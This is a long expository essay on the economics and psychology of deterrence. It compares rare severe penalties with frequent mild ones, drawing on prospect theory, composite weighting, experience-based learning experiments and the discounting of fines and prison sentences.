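People who overweight a small chance of being caught are easier to deter with rare, severe penalties than Becker's formula implies, but people who ignore that chance may not be deterred by any penalty an enforcer could impose. Experiments have found both reactions, and how common each is affects how far an enforcer can safely cut checks. Both occur when people are told the probability, for example through a published audit rate. People who learn the odds from experience can behave differently.

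### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. Economists now use a revised version, cumulative prospect theory, which the two introduced in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Cumulative prospect theory changes both parts of the expected utility calculation.

In place of utility over total wealth, it has a value function over gains and losses. People measure these from a reference point, such as the income they would have if they obeyed the law. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates give

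v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x.

The factor 2.25 reflects loss aversion, meaning that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The exponent makes each further dollar count for less, so losing $2,000 is only 1.84 times as bad as losing $1,000. This makes the function convex for losses, a shape associated with risk seeking.

The theory replaces the probability p with a decision weight w(p), which is usually larger than p when p is small. Tversky and Kahneman estimated these weights from 25 graduate students' choices between gambles and sure amounts. The median student considered a 1 per cent chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the average loss from the gamble is $4. The students' choices were risk averse 80 per cent of the time when the chance of a loss was 10 per cent or less, but risk seeking 87 per cent of the time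 when it was at least 50 per cent.

Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Amos Tversky found a similar reaction in surveys about an insurance policy with a 1 per cent chance of not paying out. Expected utility theory implies that people should want a discount of about 1 per cent, but they wanted more than 20 per cent.

People can overweight a probability even when they know what it is. In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, Barberis distinguishes overestimating a probability from overweighting it. A person may overestimate a 0.001 chance as 0.002, and then give it a weight above 0.002 when choosing. Participants in these experiments knew the odds, so their choices reflect overweighting.

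The most widely used formula for the weights comes from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

If α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p. A smaller α bends the curve so that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and a larger β lowers the whole curve. With β = 1, the curve crosses the line w(p) = p at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the value of α.

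With α = 0.5 and β = 1, w(0.01) is about 0.117 and w(0.0001) is about 0.048, so a hundredfold cut in the probability reduces its weight by only about three fifths. Two chances in a million get just 10 per cent more weight than one in a million, which fits Prelec's remark that such chances feel much the same.

### Why overweighting helps the enforcer

If w(p) replaced p in the expected utility formula, a person could prefer a sure $100 to a coin toss that pays either $100 or $101. With the parameters above, w(0.5) is 0.435, so the weights on the two outcomes add up to only 0.87. A person with linear utility would therefore value the toss at about $87, even though it can't pay less than $100.

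Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, avoids this by weighting the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. A violator keeps the full gain with probability 1 − p, so escaping gets the weight w(1 − p) and the penalty gets what remains, 1 − w(1 − p). If value is linear in money, he obeys when

y0 + b − [1 − w(1 − p)] · F ≤ y0,

which makes the break-even penalty b/(1 − w(1 − p)).

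| Probability of detection p | Weight on the penalty | Break-even penalty if risk neutral | Break-even penalty with overweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.277 | 10b | 3.6b |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 100b | 10.5b |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 1,000b | 32b |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 10,000b | 100b |

For small p, the weight on the penalty is close to the square root of p, so an enforcer who cuts checks by a factor of 100 has to raise the penalty only about tenfold. If the most a violator can pay is 100b, overweighting lowers the smallest p that deters from 0.01 to about 0.0001.

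These parameters imply fairly strong overweighting of small probabilities. With α = 0.65, a value Prelec uses to illustrate very small probabilities, the break-even penalty is about 20b at p = 0.01 and 400b at p = 0.0001. Both are still far below the risk-neutral figures.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi prove that Becker's result still holds under rank-dependent utility. The weight on the penalty, 1 − w(1 − p), is positive whenever p is, because w is strictly increasing and w(1) = 1. So if utility falls without limit as losses grow, then for every positive p some finite penalty deters. They also show that a penalty of b/(1 − w(1 − p)) is enough to deter anyone whose utility is linear or concave, whatever the shape of w.

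They then ask whether the enforcer saves money by moving along this schedule. It always does if severity costs nothing. If severity is costly, as with longer prison sentences, the saving from a 1 per cent cut in p must exceed the cost of the rise in F needed to maintain deterrence. For a risk-neutral person, F must rise by 1 per cent. With α = 0.5 and a small p, half a per cent is enough, so overweighting also strengthens the case for severe punishments that the state has to pay for.

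### Losses from a reference point

Cumulative prospect theory adds the value function, which complicates the trade. Suppose the reference point is the income from obeying, y0. A violator who escapes gains b, and one whom the enforcer catches loses F − b. The theory weights gains and losses separately, so the penalty gets the weight w(p) directly, and the person obeys if

2.25 · w(p) · (F − b)^0.88 ≥ w(1 − p) · b^0.88.

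The next table solves this for F, first with true probabilities and then with Prelec's weights at α = 0.5.

| Probability of detection p | Risk neutral | Value function with true probabilities | Value function with overweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10b | 5.8b | 2.5b |
| 0.01 | 100b | 75b | 5.1b |
| 0.001 | 1,000b | 1,020b | 8.6b |
| 0.0001 | 10,000b | 14,000b | 13b |

Loss aversion lowers the break-even penalty at every p. Convex value for losses raises it, because each addition to the penalty hurts less than the last, and this effect grows with the size of the penalty. If people weight probabilities accurately, the penalty has to rise almost fourteenfold for each tenfold cut in p, so it eventually exceeds b/p, the break-even penalty for a risk-neutral person. Overweighting small probabilities has the opposite effect. At p = 0.0001, a penalty of 13 times the gain is enough to deter,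 far less than b/p.

Dhami and al-Nowaihi prove that, under cumulative prospect theory with Prelec's weighting function and α below 1, the threat eventually outweighs the gain if the penalty is set at b/p and p, the chance of being caught, approaches zero. The value of the loss grows roughly like 1/p^0.88, so its contribution to the decision grows like w(p)/p^0.88. This ratio rises without limit because w(p) shrinks more slowly than any power of p. The result also holds for people who use other reference points, including those who take pride in honest income and those who regret the money they could have made.

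The proof works only if losses can grow without limit in how bad they feel, as well as in money. Suppose the worst thing that could happen to a violator feels 20 times as bad as the gain feels good. Then no penalty deters him once p is below about 0.048 if he weighs probabilities accurately, or below about 0.00012 if he overweights small ones. Dhami and al-Nowaihi's earlier paper, *Hang 'em with probability zero* (2006), concluded that Becker's result fails in plausible cases under prospect theory, so the answer depends on the assumptions.

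A more serious weakness is that there is little data on very small probabilities. The lowest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was 0.01, and they claim a good fit for their weighting function, which differs from Prelec's, only between 0.05 and 0.95. Prelec derives his formula, including its steep slope near zero, from an assumption about gambles that must succeed several times in a row. The bottom row of each table is therefore an extrapolation.

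### The puzzle

If the extrapolation is right, rare and severe penalties should work better than Becker thought. In *Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) argue that people's behaviour suggests the opposite. They call this conflict between Becker's result and the evidence the Becker paradox, and conclude that the leading alternatives to expected utility make the paradox worse.

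Much ordinary lawbreaking is not evidence of a paradox, because the penalties are too small. At American audit rates of 1.7 per cent, someone who overweights small probabilities as in the first table would need a penalty of about 8b to be deterred, but the usual surcharge brings the penalty to only 1.2b. Testing for the paradox requires a penalty that is both rare and very large.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami find one in traffic. A driver who runs a red light risks death to save, at most, the minute or so that the light takes to change. The economist Avner Bar-Ilan used Israeli accident data to work out how bad an injury must be for its risk alone to deter a risk-neutral driver. The answer was a loss equivalent to 0.9 days for a slight injury, 13.9 days for a serious one and 69.4 days for a fatal one. These are break-even penalties, b/p, with b equal to one minute, and they imply a chance of death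 of about 1 in 100,000. Almost everyone would give up more than 69 days to avoid dying, yet running red lights causes some 260,000 accidents a year in the United States.

Many of the usual explanations for why severe penalties fail do not apply to this example, because no jury can refuse to convict, no official can take a bribe, and the driver cannot escape the penalty through bankruptcy. People who use a phone while driving take a similar gamble. Before 1985, only 10 to 20 per cent of American motorists wore seat belts voluntarily, although evidence that belts save lives was public.

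But nobody tells a driver at a red light that the chance of death is 1 in 100,000. She may think she is more skilful than average, see that the road is empty, or have run many lights without harm. Any of these could explain why she runs the light, even if she wouldn't ignore a small probability she had been told. Some field evidence for overweighting is ambiguous in the same way. Barberis notes that people who choose home insurance with a low deductible may be overweighting the chance of a claim or overestimating it.

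### Dropping small probabilities

In the original 1979 theory, Kahneman and Tversky supposed that people first edit a gamble into a simpler form and may discard very unlikely outcomes as they do so. They wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted", and drew a weighting function with breaks near 0 and 1. The 1992 version replaced this with a continuous function and dropped the editing step, although Tversky and Kahneman still warned that people may neglect very small probabilities altogether. The puzzle therefore comes from applying the continuous function to very small probabilities, where the two did not trust it.

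al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Composite Prospect Theory*, put the editing step back in a smooth form. Their weighting function joins three pieces of Prelec's. The middle piece has α below 1, so people still overweight moderately small probabilities. The pieces at the two ends have exponents above 1. Near zero, the weight falls much faster than the probability, and w(p)/p approaches zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that the switch comes at p = 0.01 and the exponent below it is 4. With the value function above, a penalty of about 5b still deters at p = 0.01. At p = 0.001, the weight is about 1 in 52,000, and the break-even penalty is roughly 91,000b. At p = 0.0001, deterring someone who would gain $100 would take a penalty of more than 3 × 10^18 dollars.

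Strictly speaking, Becker's result still holds under the composite function, because the weight is never quite zero and the value of losses has no lower limit. But for any penalty an enforcer could really impose, a weight so close to zero has the same effect as zero. Even an infinite fine would not deter a person who completely discards the possibility of being caught, as in the 1979 version.

Under this theory, if everyone has the same threshold, the best policy is to check just often enough to keep the chance of detection above it. People then overweight that chance, so a moderate fine deters them very well. If the chance falls slightly below the threshold, people ignore it and deterrence collapses. Raising the fine can't restore deterrence, so the enforcer has to check more often.

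al-Nowaihi and Dhami do not think that everyone has such a threshold. They cite evidence that some people attend mainly to the probability of a loss and disregard it when it is low enough, while others attend mainly to its size. They believe that people who disregard low probabilities predominate, but give no figure.

That missing figure affects whether cutting p is worthwhile. In the first section's population of 10,000 people, cutting p from 0.01 to 0.001 saves $4,500 in checks. If 30 per cent of them ignore any chance below 0.01, the cut produces 3,000 more violations and is worthwhile only if each does less than $1.50 of net harm. If the share is 1 per cent, the cut produces 100 more violations and is worthwhile as long as each does less than $45 of net harm.

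### Where is the threshold?

Insurance is the closest parallel to Becker's trade. A researcher can make a loss rarer and larger while keeping the expected loss the same, as an enforcer would with a penalty, and see whether people still pay to avoid it. Howard Kunreuther and colleagues did this in the 1970s and, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami report, found that purchases fell sharply when the probability of loss was below some level, whether the premium was fair, too high or subsidized. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports a similar result from a series of laboratory studies, in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.

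The 1977 paper offers two explanations: people ignore risks below some probability threshold, or they weigh all risks but have a utility function that is convex over losses. How demand for insurance falls as losses become rarer could help to separate the two. If people use true probabilities and the utility function has an exponent of 0.88, each tenfold cut in probability at a constant expected loss makes the risk feel about 24 per cent less bad, so demand should fall gradually. *The Behavioral Economics of Insurance* treats a sudden drop in demand as an established fact, and that fits a threshold better.

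However, the evidence that people ignore small chances of loss is weaker than it seems. In a later experiment, people who risked losing real money they had earned bought more insurance as the loss became rarer, with the expected loss and the premium's mark-up held constant, as overweighting predicts. This suggests that hypothetical questions may exaggerate neglect, or that people fail to insure their homes for reasons other than the low probability.

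One reason people ignore a small risk may be that they never think about it. Kunreuther and colleagues suspected that most homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes had not considered how they would recover. Attention also seems to explain another of al-Nowaihi and Dhami's examples, in which American women made little use of breast cancer examinations until the well-publicized mastectomies of Betty Ford and Happy Rockefeller. The publicity did not change any woman's chance of having cancer, so a fixed threshold in p cannot explain why behaviour changed, unless women had also misjudged the probability.

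As it stands, the composite theory describes the failure of rare penalties more than it explains it. Its weighting function falls away near zero because people seemed to ignore small probabilities, which is the same behaviour the theory is meant to explain. Either result fits the theory, because p can be placed below the threshold if a rare penalty fails and above it if the penalty works. The theory does usefully connect this failure with people's reluctance to insure, and that connection suggests a test. Researchers could estimate each person's threshold from insurance choices with stated odds, then see whether it predicts when that person stops responding to a stated penalty. If the thresholds did not match, the theory would need a separate one for each setting and would predict very little.

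How an authority presents the odds may also move people across the threshold. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, consider telling people their total chance of a loss over a longer period. For example, a flood risk of 1 per cent a year amounts to about 26 per cent over 30 years, and the larger figure may persuade more people to insure. In six experiments with real incentives, Chaudhry and colleagues found that the effect of presenting risk this way stayed the same size when people made decisions from experience.

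An enforcer could tell people their chance of being caught over a year instead of on a single day. A commuter who dodges the fare on 250 days a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught each time, has a 22 per cent chance of being caught at least once that year. If she would ignore the daily figure but pay attention to the annual one, the enforcer can recover some deterrence without adding checks.

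## Why do people who learn from experience underweight rare penalties?

People who learn about punishment from experience tend to base each choice on a few remembered cases, which usually don't include a rare penalty. A larger penalty doesn't help if the person recalls no penalty at all. Many offenders have to learn from experience because nobody tells them the probability of punishment. A driver who speeds on her way to work can only go by her own record, and perhaps by what has happened to people she knows. It helps the enforcer that people remember extreme events unusually well, and that an early punishment can put someone off a violation for good.

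### Stated odds and experienced odds

Psychologists study this kind of learning with two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each button pays or costs money at odds the participant doesn't know. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes three versions. In the first, people try both buttons for free and then make a single choice that counts. In the second, every press counts, and people see only the outcome of the button they pressed. The third is the same, except that people also see what the other button would have given.

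In *Small feedback‐based decisions and their limited correspondence to description‐based decisions* (Barron and Erev, 2003), participants chose between two buttons, and every press counted towards their payoff. In one problem, pressing the first button always lost them 3 points, while pressing the second lost them 32 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Someone deciding whether to break a rule faces the same choice if obeying means giving up a gain of 3 and violating means a 0.1 chance of a penalty of 32. The break-even penalty is 30, so a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would obey. Across 400 rounds, participants pressed the risky button 60 per cent of the time.

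*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment that used the same problem and five others with 100 Israeli students. Half of the students read the odds, and the other half tried the buttons for free before choosing. The sure loss of 3 was chosen by 64 per cent of those who read the odds and 28 per cent of those who had only tried the buttons. Both groups made just one choice that counted in each problem, so repetition can't explain the difference. Across the six problems, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if people who learn from experience underweight rare outcomes.

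Another of Barron and Erev's problems counts against the idea, implied by prospect theory's value function, that people simply like to gamble when every option is a loss. In this problem, which *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (Barron and Yechiam, 2009) discusses, people chose between a sure loss of 9 and a 90 per cent chance of losing 10. They took the gamble only 37 per cent of the time. A taste for gambling with losses would have made the risky button popular in both problems. Underweighting the rare outcome makes that button attractive in the first problem but unattractive in this one, where the rare outcome is losing nothing.

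### Why a larger penalty does not help

The students in Hertwig and colleagues' experience group tried the two buttons a median of 15 times in all. With so few trials, people are more likely to see a rare event too few times than too many. If 1,000 people each make 20 draws at a probability of 0.1, about 392 see the event fewer than the expected two times and about 323 see it more than twice. In the experiment, 78 per cent saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the event was bad, people who had seen it too rarely chose the option that contained it 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the others.

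People may base their choices on even fewer cases than they have seen. In one family of models, a person draws a few past cases from memory at random and takes the option that did better in them. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* (Erev and Marx, 2023) reports that models of this kind won four competitions to predict people's choices. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (Mason, Ludvig and colleagues, 2023), a sample of three cases fitted the participants best.

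Suppose a person decides whether to obey a rule by recalling k of his past violations. Each violation brought him a gain of b, and each one detected brought a penalty of F, so he obeys only if the penalties he recalls add up to at least kb. If the probability of detection is p = 0.01 and k = 10, the chance that he recalls no penalty is 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, and he then violates the rule however large F is. When he does recall a penalty, F = 10b is enough to stop him, so raising F further has no effect.

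The table shows how often he obeys if the enforcer keeps the expected penalty at 2b, twice what would deter a risk-neutral person who knew p.

| Probability of detection p | Penalty | Obeys if he recalls 3 cases | Obeys if he recalls 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4b | 88% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 10b | 49% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 20b | 27% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 40b | 14% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 200b | 3% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 2,000b | 0.3% | 1% |

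Once F is at least kb, he obeys with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is close to kp when p is small. Halving the checks then roughly halves how often he obeys, and no increase in the fine can make up for it. Risk aversion and probability weighting change the size of the break-even penalty, but this person has no break-even penalty when p is low, because on most occasions he has no penalty in mind to weigh. (A system in training can miss a rare penalty in a similar way, if the sampled episodes contain none.)

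Even people with perfect memories would underweight rare penalties to some extent, because many would have no penalty to remember. Someone who has broken a rule 30 times, with a 1 per cent chance of a penalty each time, has a 74 per cent chance of never having been penalised. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this kind of sampling error explains why people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they are told them. Barron and Ursino (2013) reply in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain.

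One of Barron and Yechiam's experiments supports that reply. They had 24 students choose 100 times between a sure loss of 3 points and a 15 per cent chance of losing 20, so both options lost 3 points on average. After each choice, the students saw the outcomes of both options. They all saw the same sequence, in which the large loss came up exactly 15 times, as often as its probability implied. In the second half, they chose the gamble 80 per cent of the time. Yet when Barron and Yechiam asked for the chance of a large loss in the next round, the average answer was 27 per cent, and the students had seen it in only about 16 per cent of rounds. Fifteen of the students both overestimated the chance of the large loss and chose as if it were rarer than it was.

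This result makes surveys of offenders hard to interpret. Someone may tell a researcher that the police catch a quarter of all burglars and still behave as if they caught hardly any. However, students who gave a higher chance of loss tended to avoid the gamble, so their estimates were still related to their choices.

Forgetting seems to be only part of the explanation. Barron and Yechiam's students became more careful right after a large loss, taking the gamble 56 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent after a round without one. But Erev and Marx describe experiments where people responded least to a rare outcome three rounds after it occurred, and most 11 to 16 rounds after. Fading memory alone would not produce this pattern. They suggest that people look for past situations that resemble the present one. Few past situations include a recent rare loss, so someone who has just had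 one has few similar situations to draw on.

### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

In *Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment*, Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues (2021) tested what this implies for enforcement. Across four studies, they gave 816 students and online workers many chances to earn more by reporting a false result. In earlier experiments, which had favoured severe punishment, people read the odds and decided once.

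At first, nobody checked the reports. Then the researchers announced that they would verify a random sample and fine participants for each false report they found. One group faced frequent checks with small fines, and the other faced rare checks with large fines. The expected fine was the same for both groups, so a risk-neutral offender in Becker's model would have cheated equally often under either policy, and a risk-averse one would have cheated less often under the rare, large fines.

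In all four studies, the frequent small fines reduced cheating more than the rare large ones. The difference was larger among participants who had cheated more before the checks began, perhaps because those who rarely cheated had little room to improve. It was also larger when checks were rarer, and it disappeared when both policies involved moderate probabilities. The table above shows a similar pattern. For someone who recalls ten cases, cutting p from 0.5 to 0.2 at the same expected penalty lowers obedience by only six percentage points, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers obedience by 55.

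According to the American Technion Society's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* (2021), an account of the research for general readers, when enforcement catches fewer than 10 per cent of violations, raising that share by a few percentage points drastically reduces violations. The small-sample model also predicts a large effect in this range. With ten recalled cases, raising p from 0.02 to 0.05 increases obedience from 18 to 40 per cent.

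Participants who knew the size of the fine in advance, but not how often checks would happen, also cheated less under frequent small fines than under rare large ones. Many laws leave people in that position, because the statute specifies the fine but nobody announces the inspection rate. The frequent small fines worked better even though participants who had never paid the large fine knew it existed. The American Technion Society's explanation is that a heavy punishment deters at first, but the effect soon wears off.

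People may underweight rare outcomes even when they know the odds. In an experiment that Erev and Marx describe, people were told the exact odds, then chose 25 times between a sure 2 points and a gamble that paid 101 points with a 1 per cent chance and otherwise 1 point. In the first five rounds, before they saw any outcomes, they took the gamble 55 per cent of the time. Once they saw the result of each choice, the figure fell to 41 per cent, although they learned nothing new about the odds. If penalties work the same way, a published audit rate may deter people strongly when they first read it and less as they repeatedly escape punishment. The overweighting that psychologists find with stated probabilities would then help an enforcer most in deterring first offences.

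Frequent checks cost more than rare ones even when the expected fine is the same, so the experiments don't show whether frequent checks are worth paying for. Suppose 10,000 people each have one chance to violate, recall ten cases and behave as in the table, and each check costs $50. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 costs another $45,000 and prevents about 5,600 violations, or roughly $8 per violation prevented. That is worth paying if each violation does $100 of harm, but not if it does $5.

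The stakes in such experiments are small, and Teodorescu and colleagues limit their recommendation to recurring violations by people who aren't criminals. Speeding, fare dodging and false expense claims fit that description. Someone considering the only large fraud of his life has no experience of similar cases, so he may depend much more on what he has read or heard.

Erev and Marx give a practical example from university exams. Proctors normally drew a map of where students sat, which could later help prove cheating and justify a harsh punishment. The researchers asked some proctors to delay drawing the map and instead move to the front row any student who seemed to be looking around. Moving took about a minute of the student's time, and cheating fell. The move may also have made cheating harder, since a student in the front row has fewer papers to look at.

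### When people do not connect the penalty with the act

Rare penalties can also fail because people never work out what caused them. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), participants clicked on two planets to earn points. Clicking on one planet sometimes brought a spaceship that took away part of their total. In the third experiment, 53 people faced a 40 per cent chance of a spaceship that took 10 per cent of their points, and 41 people faced a 10 per cent chance of one that took 40 per cent. The expected loss was the same for both groups, but the group with frequent, mild losses was better at learning to avoid the harmful planet.

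The researchers then told everyone which planet brought the attacks, and made them pass a test on this before continuing. Of the 94 participants, 33 had already learned to avoid the harmful planet, and 39 began to avoid it after reading the explanation. The other 22 still did not avoid it, and people who had faced the rare, severe losses were more likely to be in this group. These 22 disliked losing points as much as anyone else. But many of them still blamed the wrong planet, which suggests that they had learned a false belief from experience and kept it even after reading the correction.

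A court normally tells an offender what the punishment is for, so this kind of confusion should matter less in law than it did in the game. It may matter more where no one explains the harm, as when an employee never learns that they lost a promotion because of repeated lateness.

### Extreme events are easier to remember

The calculation with ten cases assumes that all past cases are equally likely to come to mind. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue that this would be a poor way to decide. Someone who thought of outcomes only as often as they occur would need to consider almost 700,000 cases to have an even chance of including a one-in-a-million disaster. In their account, people can do better by thinking of extreme outcomes more often than they occur, then giving each one less weight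 to correct for this.

In the ideal version of their model, the chance that an outcome comes to mind is proportional to its probability multiplied by its distance from the average outcome. If a violation ends in either escape or a penalty, escape is more common but closer to the average, and the two effects cancel exactly. Half of the cases that come to mind are therefore penalties, whatever the probability p of a penalty. At p = 0.01 and a penalty of 200b, someone who recalls ten cases this way, and corrects for having thought of too many penalties, obeys 83 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent. If people recalled outcomes this way, an enforcer could still replace checks with larger penalties.

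Mason and colleagues measured how much less often people gamble when the rare bad outcome is also an extreme one. In one condition, people chose between a sure loss of 4 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the game. In another, they chose between a sure gain of 36 and a gamble that paid 40 but had a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing, which was bad but not extreme. Once they had learned the odds, people took the gamble 79 per cent of the time in the first condition and 91 per cent in the second. So the extreme outcome made them somewhat more careful, but most choices were still consistent with underweighting it.

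The comparison isn't perfect, because the first gamble involves losses and the second involves gains. A loss of 40 points is also only ten times the sure loss, and nobody is likely to remember it for years. A prison sentence or the loss of a house might come to mind far more readily, but researchers can't ethically test penalties of that size in a laboratory.

### Learning that stops too early

An early penalty can deter someone more than the odds justify, because a person who becomes too pessimistic about a violation stops committing it and never finds out that he was wrong. Jerker Denrell and James March described this in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one. Further experience can correct a person who is too optimistic, since he keeps committing the violation.

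Suppose that each violation brings a gain of b, the probability of being caught is p = 0.01, and the penalty is 50b. The expected penalty is half the gain, so a risk-neutral person who knew the odds would violate. Someone who doesn't know the odds might instead remember every outcome and stop once his violations have brought him no overall profit. The enforcer has about a 40 per cent chance of catching him within his first 50 violations, in which case the penalty cancels everything he has gained and he stops. A penalty of 200b would cancel the gains from 200 violations, and the chance of catching him at least once in that many is 87 per cent.

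Severity therefore deters people with long memories, because a larger penalty outweighs a longer run of escapes. But it deters them only after they have been caught. If an enforcer cuts checks tenfold, so that p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, someone who continues until his first penalty commits 100 violations on average instead of 10, including the one detected.

The hot stove effect also depends on what people see after they stop. A driver who has given up speeding can still see others speed without consequences, but a taxpayer who has stopped hiding income rarely learns what happened with her neighbours' returns. In experiments by Barron and Yechiam and by Mason and colleagues, participants saw the outcomes of both options, so none could remain pessimistic for lack of evidence. These results may exaggerate how many people would keep taking the risk in cases like the taxpayer's. Even so, Barron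 and Erev's participants took the risky option most of the time when they saw only the outcomes of their own choices.

### What people believe about the chance of being caught

Changing the probability of punishment, p, affects behaviour only if people notice. In a 2005 study, Gary Kleck and colleagues asked residents of 54 large American urban counties about the punishment of common crimes and compared their answers with official figures. Perceived and actual risk were almost uncorrelated. Most residents had presumably never committed these crimes, and people who often commit them may be better informed.

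People also do not seem to infer the probability of detection from the size of the penalty. They could take a severe penalty as a sign that the authorities take an offence seriously and look for it, or that the authorities rely on the threat because they hardly look. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, tested this with 675 participants in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points intended for a charity. This person knew the fine, which ranged from 100 to 1,900 points, but had to guess the probability of detection that another member had chosen. A correct guess earned them money.

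When a member of the group had chosen the fine, higher fines came with higher probabilities of detection, but potential takers guessed about the same probability at every fine. An enforcer who raises fines therefore shouldn't expect people to think that checks have become more frequent. But the experiment allowed no probability below 0.25, so it doesn't show what people would infer from a fine so large that it only makes sense if checks are extremely rare.

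Personal experience changes beliefs about the risk of arrest. Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran studied serious juvenile offenders in the United States and reported in 2011 that someone who commits one crime and is arrested for it perceives this risk as about 6 per cent higher than if he had escaped. More experienced offenders responded less. Pogarsky, Roche and Pickett (2018), in *Offender Decision-Making in Criminology*, treat such updating as evidence that incentives influence decisions to offend.

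Bayesian learning, in which a person combines an initial belief with new evidence, would explain the weaker response of experienced offenders. A beginner might put the chance of arrest at 0.3 and hold this belief as firmly as if he had seen three arrests in ten crimes. An arrest for his first crime would raise his estimate to 4/11, or 0.36, and escaping arrest would lower it to 3/11, or 0.27. After 90 crimes without an arrest, his estimate would be down to 0.03, and an arrest for the next crime would raise it only to 0.04. Rare enforcement can thus deter beginners for a while because they exaggerate the risk, but those who offend anyway gradually learn that they are fairly safe.

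Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, found a much stronger response to speeding tickets, using speed camera records that followed more than a million cars over several years. After a driver received a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and reoffending by 70 per cent. Higher fines added little. The response may be stronger partly because a ticketed driver learns exactly where a camera is, while an arrested burglar gets no such information.

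Lucian Bebchuk and Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that smaller penalties can be better when people's estimates of p vary, even if those estimates are right on average. The larger the fine, the more a given error about p changes the perceived expected penalty. Some people then commit violations that do more harm than good, while others avoid violations that would be beneficial on balance.

For example, if each violation does $100 of harm and people's gains are spread evenly between $0 and $200, an expected fine of $100 would deter exactly those who gain less than the harm they cause. But suppose half the population underestimates p, the probability of being fined, by half a percentage point, and the other half overestimates it by the same amount.

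| True probability of detection p | Fine | Expected fine as people perceive it | Average loss from errors, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $50 or $150 | $6.25 |
| 0.1 | $1,000 | $95 or $105 | $0.06 |

If a check costs $50, raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 costs $4.50 per person and saves about $6.19, so the smaller fine is better. This depends on the error in people's estimates of p staying the same size as p rises. If people misjudged p by half its true value at every level, the perceived expected fines would be $50 and $150 in both rows, and the argument would fail. Kleck and colleagues' finding that perceived risk hardly follows actual risk suggests that errors aren't proportional to p.

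If nobody should commit an act, the only people whose errors matter are those who underestimate the probability of being caught, and the enforcer may need a higher fine to deter them. A higher fine won't deter people who think they will never be caught, so the enforcer has to convince them that they could be.

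## How do delay and present bias limit the use of severity?

Delay limits the use of severity mainly when the penalty is prison. Deterring an impatient person takes a larger fine, but the increase is proportionally the same at every probability of detection, so an enforcer can still raise fines and check less often. A longer prison sentence adds years at the end, which an impatient person discounts most, and below some probability of detection even a life sentence doesn't deter. Offenders seem to discount future years in prison heavily, but we can't tell from the available data whether they also have present bias, an extra preference for whatever happens now.

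### Fines that come later

Under steady (exponential) discounting, each year of delay reduces the weight of a future event by the same proportion. If the yearly discount factor δ is 0.9, a $1,000 fine counts as much as $900 today if it is due in one year, and $810 if it is due in two. Present bias further multiplies the weight of anything that isn't immediate by a factor β, which is below 1. If β is 0.7, the same fine counts as much as $630 today if it is due in one year, and $567 if it is due in two.

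Someone who gains b now and risks a fine F after t years obeys if

p · βδ^t · F ≥ b,

so the break-even penalty is b/(pβδ^t). For a gain of $100 and a two-year delay, the values above make it $1,764 at p = 0.1 and $17,637 at p = 0.01. Both are 1.76 times the figure for a patient person, so Becker's trade works as before until the fine reaches its ceiling. If violators own $20,000, that happens at p = 0.0088 for the impatient person and at p = 0.005 for the patient one.

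The enforcer could also collect the fine sooner. Collecting it after a month would lower the break-even penalty from 1.76 to 1.44 times b/p. Only an immediate fine would bring it down to b/p, because β applies to a delay of any length.

### Years added at the end of a sentence

Suppose that every year in prison is equally bad and that the sentence starts at once. With steady discounting, a sentence of s years weighs as much as

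1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(s−1) = (1 − δ^s)/(1 − δ)

years without discounting. With δ = 0.9, a 10-year sentence has a weight of about 6.5 years and a 20-year sentence about 8.8. Doubling the sentence therefore adds 35 per cent to the threat, whereas doubling the probability of punishment adds 100 per cent. An enforcer who halves p and doubles the sentence from 10 to 20 years loses a third of the deterrent. No sentence, however long, reaches a weight of 10.

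*On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) analyses this case alongside others in which prison becomes harder or easier to bear over time. In one example, a person discounts at 25 per cent a year and faces a 50 per cent chance of 10 years in prison. Raising the sentence by a fifth, to 12 years, increases the expected discounted burden by about 4 per cent, while raising the chance by a fifth, to 60 per cent, increases it by 20 per cent.

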